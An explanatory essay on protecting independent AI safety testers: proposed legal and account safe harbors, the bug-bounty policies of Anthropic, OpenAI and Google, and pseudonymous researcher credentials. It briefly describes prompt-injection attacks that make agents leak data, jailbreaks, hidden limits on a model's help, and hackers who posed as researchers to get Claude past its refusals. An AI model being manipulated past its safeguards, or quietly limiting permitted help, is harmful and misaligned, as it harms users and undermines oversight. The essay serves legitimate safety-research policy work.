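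### Two promises and an outside reviewer

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue a tester who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. The tester would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Most importantly, the company could not be the only judge of whether the tester had acted in good faith. If they disagreed, the tester could defend the work in court.

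A company can't promise immunity from criminal law. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, even for a test, so the researchers wanted governments to protect that work separately.

The second promise, a technical safe harbor, covers testers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith testers, and would reinstate those it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

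A company could let independent bodies vet researchers in advance to help it tell testers from attackers. For example, a university might receive API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, and give them to testers it trusts. The company could trace any misuse to the university's keys, and the university would be responsible for it. Longpre and colleagues suggested NAIRR, the US research computing program, for a pilot. These bodies would mainly protect testers who use the same public model as everyone else, unlike the neutral bodies proposed for deeper access to models.

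The researchers saw that a company could choose only a few friendly partners. A university that is liable for misuse may also prefer its own professors to an unknown tester with no employer. For companies that refused to delegate, the researchers proposed an appeals process with published criteria, a deadline and reasons for each decision.

A promise to protect testers' accounts would also have to cover less visible penalties, such as hidden limits on a model's help. According to Willison, Claude Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that limited its help with requests about developing frontier models. Anthropic made these safeguards visible after protests in June 2026. A tester under a similar hidden limit could keep their account but get useless results.

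More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor. Three months later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. The paper asked Congress to include AI services in a proposed safe harbor for social media research, and to have the Pentagon's AI bug bounty pay for reports of unsafe model behavior as well as security flaws.

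### What the companies promise now

Anthropic runs its public bug bounty through HackerOne. Under its May 2026 rules, the bounty covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful answers or false statements by the model. Testers can report those by email.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against bounty researchers who act in good faith, "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to drop this condition. HackerOne recommends a more neutral test for ordinary security research, comparing disputed conduct with common practice in the field. Anthropic does say it will generally presume good faith if testers follow its guidelines, which exclude people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. Testers must also get written confirmation before they publish a flaw, and the policy sets no deadline for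 providing it.

The policy contains no promise to keep testers' accounts open. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, the company may warn users or limit, suspend or end their access under its general usage policy.

Anthropic has paid for some discoveries about model behavior. In May 2025, it offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many topics (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In July 2026, it still listed a bounty for flaws in its classifiers.

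OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, also excluded model behavior. Bugcrowd, which runs it, explained that safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). That is a fair reason not to pay a fixed price for each problem, but it does much less to justify leaving the people who find them without protection.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty, which covers some model behavior. For example, testers can report attacks in which text from an outsider takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. They can also report agents that cause other material harm, and answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and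 Safety Risks*.

OpenAI doesn't reward ordinary jailbreaks, but it may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. It runs a closed program for biology jailbreaks. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "academic model safety research" in 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear, and a tester without a university affiliation may not count as academic. OpenAI's announcement of the safety bounty does not promise testers protection from lawsuits or suspensions, and OpenAI refers them to the bounty's rules for details. Even researchers OpenAI invited to test unreleased models in late 2024 could lose access without notice under its *Early Access Terms* (2024).

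Google's entry in the table is older and comes from a March 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues. They found that Google had a bounty for security flaws and gave users some justification for enforcement, but they found no appeals process. Their comparison lists no safe harbor at Google, although another passage in the paper suggests the company had one.

| Company and date | Does the program cover model behavior? | Will the company refrain from suing? | Will it leave accounts open? |
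|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty, May 2026 | No | Yes, if Anthropic decides the tester acted in good faith | No promise |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Partly, but not ordinary jailbreaks | Promise from 2024 for security and academic safety research | No promise in the announcement |
| Google, March 2024 | No, only security flaws | Unclear | No promise recorded |

HackerOne customers that want to go further can adopt its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text launched on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it exempts good-faith testing from its terms of service "on a limited basis", agrees not to sue or report testers, and confirms their good faith if somebody else sues them. The protection covers unintended model behavior as well as security flaws. It does not explicitly protect testers' accounts, but a company that has waived its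 terms for a test would find it hard to justify banning a tester for breaking them.

HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic's May policy uses its own wording and doesn't mention the new text. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd. An uninvited tester who studies jailbreaks on either company's public model therefore has no clear assurance of keeping their account.

### Attackers who claim to be researchers

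Companies have a reason to be careful, because anyone can tell their appeals staff that they were working on a bug bounty. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) describes hackers who made this claim to Claude. Claude refused at first, but they eventually got past its safeguards, and Anthropic banned their accounts.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterward. An attacker who stole data or never reported the flaw would have no protection, whatever they had claimed. Under HackerOne's text, copying a model to build a competing product is also a possible sign of bad faith, so a rival laboratory would find it hard to pass off extraction as research.

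This answer works well for the promise not to sue, because a company can still sue a proven attacker months later. It is less convincing for account suspensions. If a user is asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the company can't wait to find out whether the user reports a flaw, so it may have to suspend the account first and review the case quickly. The technical safe harbor allows this because it calls for reasonable efforts and reinstatement, not a guarantee that testers will never be suspended.

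Quick review costs money, but not much for a large company. Suppose 1,000 suspended users a month claim to be researchers, and each claim takes half an hour to check. That is 500 hours of work a month, or about three full-time employees. Universities would reduce this work if they vetted their own testers in advance.

Publishing a flaw can help an attacker who would not have found it otherwise, which is why the 2024 proposal requires testers to keep some details confidential at first. Klyman and colleagues overstate the case when they say that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway.

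### Testing under a pseudonym

Anthropic and OpenAI already deal with security researchers who don't use their own names publicly. Anthropic asks bounty testers to create accounts with a HackerOne email address and put their HackerOne handle on each request. OpenAI (2025) lets people who report software flaws be credited under an alias. A handle lets the company recognize a tester's traffic, but it doesn't replace a photo-ID check where the company requires one.

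Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, a group that included people from OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed digital credentials in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that let people show a website they are human without showing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design them, describes three parties: the user, an issuer that checks the user, and the service the user wants to use. The user's device can answer the service with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

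For safety testing, the issuer would also have to check that the person is a qualified researcher. Suppose a tester in Lisbon has no university post, and a nonprofit that vets researchers acts as the issuer. The process could work like this:

1. The tester shows the nonprofit a passport and some earlier research.
2. The nonprofit puts a credential on the tester's phone. It contains a secret number, *k*, and each person gets only one.
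3. When the tester applies to an AI company, the phone combines *k* with the company's name to produce a code: code = *f*(*k*, company). The function *f* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
4. The phone also sends a proof that the nonprofit issued the credential and that the code comes from it. The company learns that a qualified researcher has applied, and sees the code but not the name.

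The tester would always have the same code at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI. If Anthropic banned the code, the tester could not get a second one there. The two companies could not tell from the codes that they were dealing with the same person.

Whether the nonprofit keeps a copy of *k* determines how much of an identity check's four functions remains. With a copy, the nonprofit can recompute the code and find the name.

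| Function | Nonprofit keeps no copy of *k* | Nonprofit keeps a copy of *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding named people or places | The nonprofit does this before it issues a credential | Same |
| Making extra accounts harder to open | One code per person at each company | Same |
| Keeping banned users out | Only at the company that banned them | The nonprofit can also cancel the credential everywhere |
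| Tracing or prosecuting someone | Not possible from the code | Possible if the nonprofit reveals the name |

The credential would protect a tester who fears a lawsuit or a hostile government more than one who fears a ban. A mistaken ban would still last, because the tester's code at that company would be permanent. The tester would also need an appeals process, in which the nonprofit could represent them without giving their name.

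Other information could reveal the tester's identity. A company that requires a payment card in the user's name would learn who the tester was, unless the nonprofit paid for the account. If the nonprofit had vetted only five people who study biological risks, the company could probably guess which one was the tester.

Investigators have a strong reason to want testers' names. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers whose work might have concerned biological weapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The researchers had concealed their location and purpose, and Anthropic didn't know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. Reliable names, unlike codes, would have let investigators look up the researchers' publications and contact their institutions, which might have cleared them.

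If the nonprofit kept a copy of *k*, it could reveal a name under conditions everyone agreed to in advance, such as a court order or evidence of an imminent attack. It would need staff who could respond within hours. For tests of bias or political flattery, a company would lose little by accepting credentials that nobody can trace. For tests that involve pathogens, it could reasonably insist that the nonprofit keep a copy of *k*. A tester who fears their own government would then have to consider whether that government could force the nonprofit to open its records.
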